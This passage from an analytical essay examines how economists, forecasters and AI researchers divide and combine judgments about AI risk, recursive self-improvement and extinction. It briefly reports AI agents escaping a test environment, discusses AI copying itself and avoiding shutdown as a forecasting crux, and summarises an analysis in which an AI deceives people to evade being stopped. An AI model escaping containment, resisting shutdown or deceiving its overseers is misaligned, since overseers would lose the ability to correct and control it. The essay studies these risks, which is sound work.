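Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them.

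Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide when to release it. AI's output and human effort replace each other poorly, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort.) In a simple version with two equally important inputs, both starting at 1,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of free code raises it by only 26%. The limit would rise if AI could do the reviewing too.

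Because this wasn't a randomised trial, the results could partly reflect developers adopting a tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. They couldn't measure quality directly, and they left out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

An outsider who asked a software specialist how much AI helps programmers might hear "180%" and pass the number to an economist. If software were 3% of the economy, the economist would calculate a gain of 5.4%. The figure for releases, 30%, would give a gain of 0.9%. Neither specialist would have made a mistake in their own subject.

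Neither figure measures danger. The number of releases could greatly understate how much AI helps an attacker, because a program that breaks into a computer needs no customers or reviewer's approval. The number of lines of code could overstate it just as much, because most code is useless for an attack.

"Alignment" is an even riskier word to use across fields. People who work on today's chatbots often use it to mean reducing unwanted answers. Growiec and Prettner use it to mean the compatibility of a machine's goals with the long-run flourishing of humanity, and they warn readers of the difference in a footnote. A researcher could truthfully report that alignment in the first sense was improving every year. If someone used that report to lower the third probability in Growiec and Prettner's formula for doom, the estimated risk would fall without any evidence about the goals of a machine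 that could take over.

### What counts as climate damage

Climate researchers ran into a similar problem with the word "damage". For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus surveyed 19 experts from the natural and social sciences about the economic effects of global warming. He found enormous differences in their answers, both across the whole group and between mainstream economists and natural scientists.

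Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, used the answers of the 18 respondents who had estimated the loss of world output. Two expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to reduce output by less than 0.3%, and two expected a loss of more than 15%. On average, the natural scientists were far more pessimistic than the mainstream economists, with environmental economists in between.

The experts disagreed partly about what to count. Those who gave high estimates tended to put more of the damage outside the national accounts, which record what people buy and sell. The accounts include a ruined harvest but not the extinction of a wild frog. Two experts could therefore expect the same floods and extinctions and give different percentages. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because they could also disagree about how well people would adapt. There were too few respondents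 to tell how much each disagreement contributed.

Nordhaus's estimate shows how hard it is to fill this kind of gap. He started from a loss of 0.25% of American income for 3°C of warming. Because that figure left out so much, he raised it to 1%, and then to 1.33% for the world. Three-quarters of the 1% figure for America was therefore an allowance for damage he hadn't measured.

When Roughgarden and Schneider replaced Nordhaus's damage estimate with either of two others published by economists, the optimal carbon tax in his model roughly doubled. They also cite researchers who oppose averaging the answers of groups that see a problem so differently. Roughgarden and Schneider mostly averaged them anyway, because some of the groups had only a few members.

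### What each forecast holds fixed

Experts can agree on what every term means and still base their forecasts on incompatible assumptions about the world. Growiec and Prettner point out that economists have often modelled AI like industrial robots, as a technology that takes over some tasks and leaves others to people.

Forecasts of AI progress simplify the world in a different way. The AI Impacts question about tasks, for example, assumed no major disruptions to science, so the answers don't account for wars, bans and financial crashes that might stop progress.

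Both simplifications are reasonable, because nobody can forecast everything at once. But suppose an economist gives a 5% chance that annual growth will exceed 5% by 2050, with something like today's AI in mind. A machine learning researcher gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to do all research by then, with today's institutions in mind. An outsider who deferred to both would expect powerful AI to be fairly likely and fast growth to be very unlikely. If powerful AI would actually give fast growth a 70% chance, then

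P(fast growth) = 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 70% = 31%

The researcher's assumption also needs correcting. If there is a 25% chance that a war, a ban or a crash would prevent such AI, its probability falls from 40% to 30%, and the chance of fast growth falls to about 25%. That is five times the economist's original answer, even though each expert was right given their own assumptions. Correcting the economist's assumption raises the estimate and correcting the researcher's lowers it, so an outsider who found only one of them would still get the wrong answer.

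Simple arithmetic can expose the conflict. If spending on AI were 1% of world output and tripled every year while the economy grew by 3% a year, spending would reach 72% of output after four years and more than twice all output after five. Anyone who expects the spending trend to last five years therefore can't also accept the forecast of 3% growth.

Climate economics also borrowed an assumption. In 2008, Timothy Lenton and other climate scientists warned that several parts of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, could reach a tipping point this century. Economists' damage estimates have typically assumed that no part would reach one before 2100. Nordhaus even cited the scientists' paper to justify leaving tipping points out.

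Conditional questions help, as when Karger and colleagues asked economists to suppose that AI would progress rapidly. But whoever writes the questions must first notice the assumption, and few economists would think to state that they assume no machine can do an economist's job.

### AI that speeds up AI research

When AI helps with AI research, machine learning and growth economics each need the other's answer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, followed the loop step by step:

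1. Researchers find a better training method, so reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026 because of such improvements.
2. With the same chips, a developer can then train a more capable system.
3. The new system helps researchers get more done.
4. They find further improvements, but each is usually harder to find than the last.

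Progress speeds up if the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration when it would happen without any more people or chips. The condition is

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better methods > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

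| Term | Nearest field | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth economics | About 1 | Methods and research effort have both improved or grown about threefold a year |
| Capability gained from better methods | Machine learning | About 6.5 | Scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power |
| Research gained from capability | None | Must exceed 0.15 | Mostly what engineers report about themselves |

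A return of 1 means that each time training methods become twice as efficient, keeping up the pace takes twice as much research. Doubling their efficiency also raises a system's score by about 4.5 points. Those points would have to roughly double the amount of research, so each point would have to add about 15%.

The loop doesn't seem to be that strong yet. In early 2025, AI gave engineers no clear gain. By 2026, after a rise of about 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points would increase research by only about half, and progress would slow unless the company kept adding people and chips.

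A machine learning researcher can report a system's score, and an economist can say what 15% more research would achieve, but connecting their results requires knowing how much research a higher score produces. Neither field has measured this, and Cunningham and colleagues write that they have "almost no evidence" about it.

The conclusion also depends on which estimates they choose. They assume that training methods become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took longer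 when they used AI but believed it had made them faster.

The loop could also grow stronger and then stop producing gains. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that stage's computing needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think a temporary spurt like this is likely. They also think AI might accelerate at narrow tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at messier work. A machine learning researcher could then correctly report an explosion in capability that an economist couldn't detect in economic data.

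*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the strength of the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones later. Watching AI's progress doesn't reveal this number, because it can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

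People often call the whole process "recursive self-improvement", a term whose meaning also shifts. According to METR (2026), some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for growth faster than exponential, and others only for growth that needs no people. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects many such definitions. One related threshold requires AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Someone who hears that recursive self-improvement has begun learns very little unless they know which definition the speaker means.

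The strength of the loop matters for existential risk because a sudden acceleration would leave less time to develop safeguards. METR's note, by two of the paper's authors, calls the calculation very loose and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. A security specialist estimating how well a developer will contain its systems in 2030 therefore needs to know about the loop, although almost nothing in her training would help her measure it.

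### When the economy and the state stop needing people

The loop between AI and AI research runs mostly inside a few companies, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one that runs through a whole society. In this scenario, people permanently lose influence because less and less depends on them, and they may eventually be unable to meet even their basic needs. The scenario requires neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor a rebellion by an AI system.

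Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff offices. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI could do all this work more cheaply, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people.

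The changes could then reinforce one another. Firms replace workers with AI because their rivals do. Workers lose income and can no longer threaten to strike, while the firms gain money to spend on lobbying and on persuading the public that this is progress. The government begins to tax AI companies instead of workers, so it no longer depends much on its citizens. It also pays everyone an income to make up for lost wages, which leaves citizens dependent on the government.

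Good answers from separate fields can combine into a bad one. An economist asked about falling wages might recommend redistribution. A political scientist asked whether the government would keep paying might point out that democracies have usually looked after their citizens. But those democracies needed their citizens' work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because redistribution makes people rely more on the state just when the state has less reason to serve them.

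A simple calculation shows why the links matter. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, on a scale of 100. Each point lost there costs them k points of influence over the state, and each point lost over the state costs them another m points over the economy. As long as k × m is below 1,

total loss over the economy = 10 ÷ (1 − k × m)

The total is about 13 points if k and m are both 0.5, and about 53 if they are both 0.9. If both reach 1, the losses continue until no influence is left. An economist who studied only the first effect would report 10 points in every case. Nobody has measured k or m, and it isn't clear what the scale would be.

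The best evidence for the scenario comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on such "rentier states", whose governments can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't need to tax them. But Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the reasons they arose. This doesn't refute the argument, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and its government still needs its citizens' work.

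The scenario also rests on a borrowed assumption, that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out this assumption in its critique of gradual scenarios. If falling wages led to riots or a collapse in demand, companies might no longer have the money to keep improving AI. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think people would find it hard to stop the process, but they don't give a probability that the process will happen.

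### The Queen's question

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed it coming. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, invited economists, bankers and officials to discuss the question and sent her a letter in July 2009.

According to the letter, many people had foreseen trouble, though not its exact form or timing. One large bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers. The difficulty was seeing the risk "to the system as a whole" rather than the risk of a particular loan or investment.

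Many specialists could easily miss this. A bank may sensibly plan to sell some of its investments if their price falls, but if every bank has the same plan, their sales push the price down further and force more sales. If every 1% fall causes sales that lower the price by another 0.8%, an initial fall of 5% becomes a fall of 25%. A risk manager who ignored the effect of banks' own sales on prices could be right for years, then disastrously wrong when many banks sold at once.

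Ten other economists soon sent the Queen another letter. They complained that the British Academy hadn't mentioned the narrow training of economists, who learned too much mathematics and too little about how real economies worked. If they were right, one discipline had failed at its own subject, and better links between specialists wouldn't have been enough. Even so, the crisis shows that thousands of competent people can each assess a part of something without anyone having a sound view of the whole.

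### Gaps that lower the risk

A gap between fields can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Someone who measured AI's usefulness by the growth in code would expect it to change the economy much faster than it has so far. Someone who extended the trend in computing power could overlook local opposition to data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

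Feedback can reduce a change as well as amplify it. In the calculation about influence, suppose people who lose power over the economy respond by voting for a government that protects them better. If each point they lose over the economy gains them half a point over the state, and each point they gain over the state restores half a point over the economy, the total loss is 8 points instead of 10. The small accidents that Carlsmith expected to teach people caution would work the same way.

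An outsider who discovers a gap between the fields doesn't know at first whether to raise her estimate of the risk or lower it. Suppose her estimate is 4%, and she thinks the true figure is as likely to be double that as half. The average of 8% and 2% is 5%, so her estimate barely changes, but she has good reason to be less sure of it.

### How divided assessment worked for the ozone layer

Specialists have sometimes divided the study of a global danger among themselves with great success. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit these gases. The treaty requires regular assessments, and separate panels cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics.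 Countries have since phased out nearly all the substances the treaty controls. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

The panels benefited greatly from an agreed unit. A substance's ozone depletion potential is the amount of ozone a kilogram of it destroys, divided by the amount a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys. A chemist can estimate this number, an engineer can use it to compare refrigerants, and a government can base a limit on it, and all three mean the same thing by it. Nobody has an equally clear unit for AI capability.

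Ozone depletion also had no strong feedback loop like the one in AI research. CFCs destroy ozone, but a thinner ozone layer doesn't help factories make more CFCs. The chemists could therefore finish most of their calculation without waiting for the economists.

Even so, none of the specialists' models had predicted the hole in the ozone layer that scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter. Scientists found the hole because researchers had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, and they found it in time to act. With AI, it isn't clear what to measure, or whether a warning would come before a catastrophe.

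### Specialities that study the gaps

New specialities have formed around some of these gaps. AI safety researchers study how training affects what a system might do with real power. The economics of transformative AI starts with the case that ordinary models of automation leave out, in which machines can do everything.

People working between the fields differ from those in the older fields mainly in having the question itself, stated clearly enough to test. Karnofsky recalls that he and his colleagues first took their ideas about this century to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't explain them precisely enough for anyone to refute them. They then spent years writing technical reports that specialists could criticise. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that AI companies could publish to measure the missing number, such as how much of their research budget they spend on running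 AI. They also suggest a randomised trial of how much more productive researchers become with a more capable system.

These specialities have less of the feedback that a field needs to own a question. Economists can estimate the strength of the research loop with each new model and find out within a year or two whether progress sped up as they predicted. They could therefore come to own that question, but nobody has feedback on whether a machine that could take over the world would try to.

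A new speciality can also borrow assumptions from another. Growiec and Prettner write that there is a consensus that the usual method of training chatbots, in which people rate their answers, won't work for transformative AI. They cite Leopold Aschenbrenner and Evan Hubinger. Both may be right, but two worried specialists aren't a consensus of machine learning researchers. A reader who found the claim in an economics paper might think that economists had checked it.

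The members of these specialities also chose to join them. Karnofsky agrees with sceptics that the discussion is too small, homogeneous and insular. Suppose 1,000 economists read the case for explosive growth and 50 find it convincing. Forty of those 50 start working on the subject, along with 10 of the other 950. A survey of the new speciality would show that 80% of its members believe in explosive growth, compared with 5% of all the economists who read the case, mostly because those who were convinced were more likely to join.

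As in Field's survey, it can be hard to tell whether people formed their opinion before or after studying the subject. For example, New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. According to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*, these economists expected warming to cost roughly 10% of world output, far more than respondents in older surveys did. They may have learned through their research that the damage would be worse, or economists who already feared it may have been more likely to take up the subject.

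Selection also affects who publishes criticism. Karnofsky worries that people who could refute his argument find it too silly to spend time on. An outsider who reads only the published work would then find many careful arguments for taking AI risk seriously and few careful replies, even if most experts had privately rejected the idea for good reasons.

Self-selection is a stronger reason to distrust a speciality's opinions than its results. METR supported the work by Cunningham and colleagues, and their lead author works there, so an outsider might be suspicious if they had only announced a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion. But they published a formula and its inputs, so an economist with no interest in AI risk could replace the threefold estimate with the tenfold one and see the answer change.

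## Who puts the parts together

Once the specialists have answered, somebody has to combine their answers into an overall view. People have tried four ways of doing this for AI risk: giving the job to one person, to a group of generalists, to people chosen because they disagree, or to a committee.

### One author and many reviewers

Open Philanthropy came closest to giving each part of the timing question to its own specialists. Its staff wrote separate reports on most of the questions Karnofsky listed, and the organisation asked outsiders to criticise them. Karnofsky then drew the overall conclusion.

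| Question | Who reviewed the report | What Karnofsky took from it |
|---|---|---|
| What would it cost to train a model as large as a human brain? | Machine learning researchers | About 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
| How much computing does a brain do? | Neuroscientists | An input to the question above |
| What do the years, researchers and money spent so far suggest? | Academics who study uncertainty and probability | 20% by 2100 |
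| Could AI cause explosive growth? | Economists | Economics gives no good reason to dismiss the idea |
| Where does the long-run trend in growth lead? | Nobody | Explosive growth between 2043 and 2065 |
| Did past forecasters exaggerate? | Nobody | Less than people now claim |

Karnofsky notes that the report on explosive growth, which economists reviewed, repeats much of the unreviewed work on the long-run trend. This is some reassurance about the unreviewed work's quality, but it also means the two reports aren't independent evidence.

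According to Karnofsky, some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but none showed that a report contradicted a clear consensus. A reviewer of Ajeya Cotra's training-cost report objected to its mix of several frameworks. One, for instance, assumes that training takes about as much computation as a child's brain does while growing up, and another assumes it takes about as much as evolution did. They can't all be right, and the reviewer thought that averaging them threw away useful information. A reviewer of the growth report agreed that AI might cause explosive growth for a while but doubted that the growth would last. The economist Benjamin Jones thought the same report treated competing growth models in a balanced way.

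Each of these comments is about a single report, so the reviewers were less well placed to notice how the reports fitted together. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson explains that Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives world growth to about 20–30% a year. Her 80% is therefore partly a forecast about growth. In Open Philanthropy's summary of his report, Davidson himself gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause explosive growth this century, and at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only every 50 years or so.

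Cotra's 80% and Davidson's 25% add up to more than 100%, although the two outcomes look nearly incompatible. Neither author necessarily made a mistake, since they may disagree with each other, or growth could explode and then slow down again. But machine learning researchers reviewed the 80% and economists reviewed the 25%, so the person combining the reports had to compare them.

Karnofsky also made a choice when he combined the figures. He treated Cotra's 80% and the roughly 70% implied by a survey of AI researchers as estimates of the probability. He put the 20% under a separate heading, as evidence about how sceptical a person should be before looking at the details. The three figures average 57%, or 75% without the 20%. His conclusion, about two-thirds, matches an average that gives the 20% roughly 15% of the weight. He published no weights and lists no outside review of this last step.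 Volunteers who later checked his essay found the two-thirds consistent with the reports, but they too wanted to know how much each report had counted.

It also matters who the combiner works for. Open Philanthropy used these estimates to decide what to fund. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that the organisation reached bad estimates through bad reasoning, and that these estimates controlled funding and crowded out saner views. Whether or not the estimates were bad, a researcher who hopes for a grant has a reason to soften criticism of the grant-maker's forecast.

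### Generalist forecasters

Another option is to give the whole question to people who are good at forecasting in general. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts, working in teams and trying to persuade one another. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 specialised in AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the following medians.

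| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, among those who answered a later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

("Extinction" in the tournament included a population below 5,000. The later survey didn't define it.)

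The last three rows show how much of the disagreement was about timing. When both groups assumed that AGI arrives by 2070, the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell from nine to six. It should have fallen close to one if the superforecasters were less worried mainly because they expected AGI later. Allowing another century for the catastrophe had a larger effect, reducing the ratio to a little over two.

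The Institute couldn't reward forecasts about 2100 for being right, so it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this best were less worried about AI. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, the median forecast for extinction was 0.24%. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may only mean that they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

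By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that neither group predicted them well. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. Across four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Overall they were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but still didn't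 clearly beat the formula.

These scores give an outsider little help in deciding between 3% and 0.38%, because participants who did well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The experts' better performance on AI benchmarks is a reason to prefer their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, though four related questions make a small test, and it is little evidence about what very capable AI would do.

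Views about timing have since changed. The Institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, which it surveyed again in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date for that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2022 superforecasters generally expected slower progress than experts, but by 2026 the two groups nearly agreed about when AGI would arrive, with superforecasters expecting it slightly sooner. The tournament suggests, however, that much of the disagreement about extinction would remain even if the groups agreed about dates.

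### People chosen because they disagree

The Institute tested this more directly in a follow-up to the tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It involved 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, debated online and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

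By the end, each side could state the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly moved. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six who lowered their figures said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to GPT-4, rather than anything a sceptic had told them.

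The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the catastrophe. Nearly all of these would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would then rate the overall risk.

In the report's invented example of a perfect crux, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, and nearly all of their disagreement is about whether AI will soon cause explosive growth.

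| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosive growth | 1% | 44% |
| Chance of extinction if it happens | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of extinction if it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Overall chance of extinction | 1% | 40% |

Once Alice and Bob learn the answer, they will almost agree, whatever it is. If economists could give it to them today, deferring to economists would settle their argument about extinction. Piecewise deference would work well if real disagreements about AI were like this.

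The best short-term crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. There were 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a concerned participant, and for 49 of those pairs this was the most useful question on the list. One fairly typical pair had the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, who was at 22.9%. A "yes" would move Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. A "no" would leave Blake at just under 0.2% and bring Yael down to 19.4%. With the chance of a "yes" at 22%, a compromise between their two estimates, the expected gap is

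0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 percentage points

They would expect the answer to close about one point of the initial 22.7-point gap. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35% on a logarithmic measure of disagreement.

Even that one point depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about the test. Yael's 22.9% is already the average of what she expects to believe after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Blake's figure is the same kind of average. If both had given a "yes" the same chance, the expected gap in percentage points would not have changed. An answer to a sub-question can be expected to narrow this kind of gap only if people already disagreed about the sub-question.

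The METR question is still open. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in the breach of Hugging Face, but a "yes" also requires them to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics had given a "yes" a 1% chance.

The participants did disagree about many of the sub-questions. The table gives the median for the concerned group first and the sceptics second. (Medians can come from different people, so they needn't fit together exactly.)

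| Sub-question | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe if "yes" | Catastrophe if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR find these dangerous abilities by the end of 2030? | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 23%, 0.1% |
| Will world growth exceed 15% in some year before 2070? | 43%, 2% | 26%, 0.5% | 20%, 0.1% |
| By 2030, will forecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction? | 40%, 20% | 25%, 0.75% | 25%, 0.2% |
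| Will three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates by 2030? | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | 32%, 0.1% |

On growth, the two groups' medians were 43% and 2%, about as far apart as Bob and Alice. Suppose economists settled on 20% and everyone deferred to them. With the concerned group's other two figures, the chance of catastrophe would be

0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 20% = 21%

With the sceptics' figures it would be

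0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.18%

The two sides now agree about this part, but their totals still differ by a factor of more than 100. Even if the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 2% for growth, its total would fall only to about 20%.

Participants also disagreed about whether rapid economic growth would signal more or less risk. Ten of the 22 thought that growth above 15% would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Both groups were split on this, so a perfect growth forecast from an economist would have reassured some participants and alarmed others.

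The question about safety researchers was expected to widen the disagreement. If the researchers halved their estimates, most of the concerned group would become much less worried, while the median sceptic's view wouldn't change. But both groups thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, the concerned group would become more worried. Each group's most informative short-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Arguing that everyone should defer to the experts is difficult when people disagree about whose change of mind counts as evidence.

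This study isn't a complete test of step four in the argument for piecewise deference. The Institute chose participants because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned ones. Participants made most of their estimates in only about ten minutes each. The sceptics also started so low that they could not expect to move far, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. Most importantly, participants considered one sub-question at a time. Ten answers together might shift an estimate far more than ten times as much as one answer would, if each strengthened the evidence from the others, or far less if they mostly repeated each other.

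### What they differed about instead

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group's median was 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

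Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap over this century to a few larger disagreements: how long AI will take to go from very capable to far better than humans at everything, how often such systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These are sub-questions too, and somebody may eventually answer them, but none will have a clear answer by 2030. The disciplines best placed to study them currently give the vaguest answers.

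Other differences weren't about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see a dangerous system first. Specialists' answers can't remove this last difference, because it determines how each group uses them. For example, the concerned group will count a theorem about power-seeking as evidence, while the sceptics will treat it only as something that might be true.

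Evidence matters to the sceptics, so the difference between them and the worried isn't just that they are different kinds of people. The sceptics' median would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR found those dangerous abilities. They don't expect to change their minds because they expect that METR won't find them.

### Committees

A committee can call on more specialists than any single author. The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. More than 100 experts contributed. Writers were responsible for separate sections, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies commented on drafts. The report divides the work by subject, into what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can manage them. It divides the risks into malicious use,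 malfunctions (which include loss of control) and wider effects on society.

The report gives no overall probability of catastrophe, and it describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. This makes sense for a document that many governments will use and that people with very different views must be able to endorse. A single number would probably have dominated every discussion of the report, and some contributors would have refused to sign it. Saeri and colleagues made a similar choice in their Delphi study when they warned readers not to add up the separate risks. But this leaves readers to combine the sections themselves. A minister who has read that AI is getting better at hacking, that safeguards are improving, and that experts disagree about loss of control still has to decide how worried to be.

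Researchers at RAND, an American institute that does much of its work on defence, divided the problem differently, by possible means of extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether an AI system that wanted to kill everyone could do it through nuclear war, engineered pathogens, or geoengineering that makes the planet too hot to live on. Scientists already study all three for other reasons, so the team could use what is known about fallout, disease and the atmosphere without first settling how AI will develop.

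They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about by any of these methods, but they couldn't rule it out. Nuclear war looked least likely to kill everyone because people are so numerous and spread out, which also makes extinction by disease difficult. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and extinction would then require finding the survivors. An AI system would also need to aim for extinction, control important physical equipment, keep running without people to maintain it, and deceive people long enough to avoid being stopped.

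Like the international report, RAND's study gives no overall probability, but it narrows the question more by listing four things that would have to be true. These requirements are close to the "many steps" that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration kept mentioning, and they give other specialists something definite to examine. For example, engineers could study how long data centres and power stations would run without staff.

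The study's limits come from how it divides the problem. It covers three methods of causing extinction, and there could be a fourth. Because it concerns extinction, it has little bearing on Carlsmith's scenario, in which people could survive but permanently lose control. A small team also chose the methods and drew the overall conclusion from the specialists' answers, much as Karnofsky did.

### Whether the combiner's judgment defeats the purpose

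This suggests an objection to piecewise deference as a whole. Outsiders were supposed to defer because they shouldn't trust their own judgment about AI risk. But someone has to choose the sub-questions, decide what the answers mean together and settle on an overall estimate. If the outsider does this, she is using the judgment she was told not to trust. If Karnofsky does it, she is deferring to him on the whole question, and by his own account no credential makes anyone an expert on that. She could look for an expert in combining answers about AI risk, but that person would have to be an expert on the whole question, and she lacked one to begin with.

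Combining answers is a smaller job than answering everything, and other people can check it more easily. The Fréchet bounds limit the totals a combiner can reach if she accepts the specialists' answers. Outsiders can also catch her typical mistakes. They need no training in neuroscience or economics to notice that two reports share evidence, that Cotra's forecast about AI is partly a forecast about growth, or that 80% and 25% add up to more than 100%. Checking Cotra's estimate of the computing power of a brain would be much harder for them.

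This reply works well for questions of timing. Karnofsky's most important choice was how to treat the 20%, and an outsider who disagreed with him could redo the calculation and get 57% or 75%. Those figures are close enough that most decisions would be the same.

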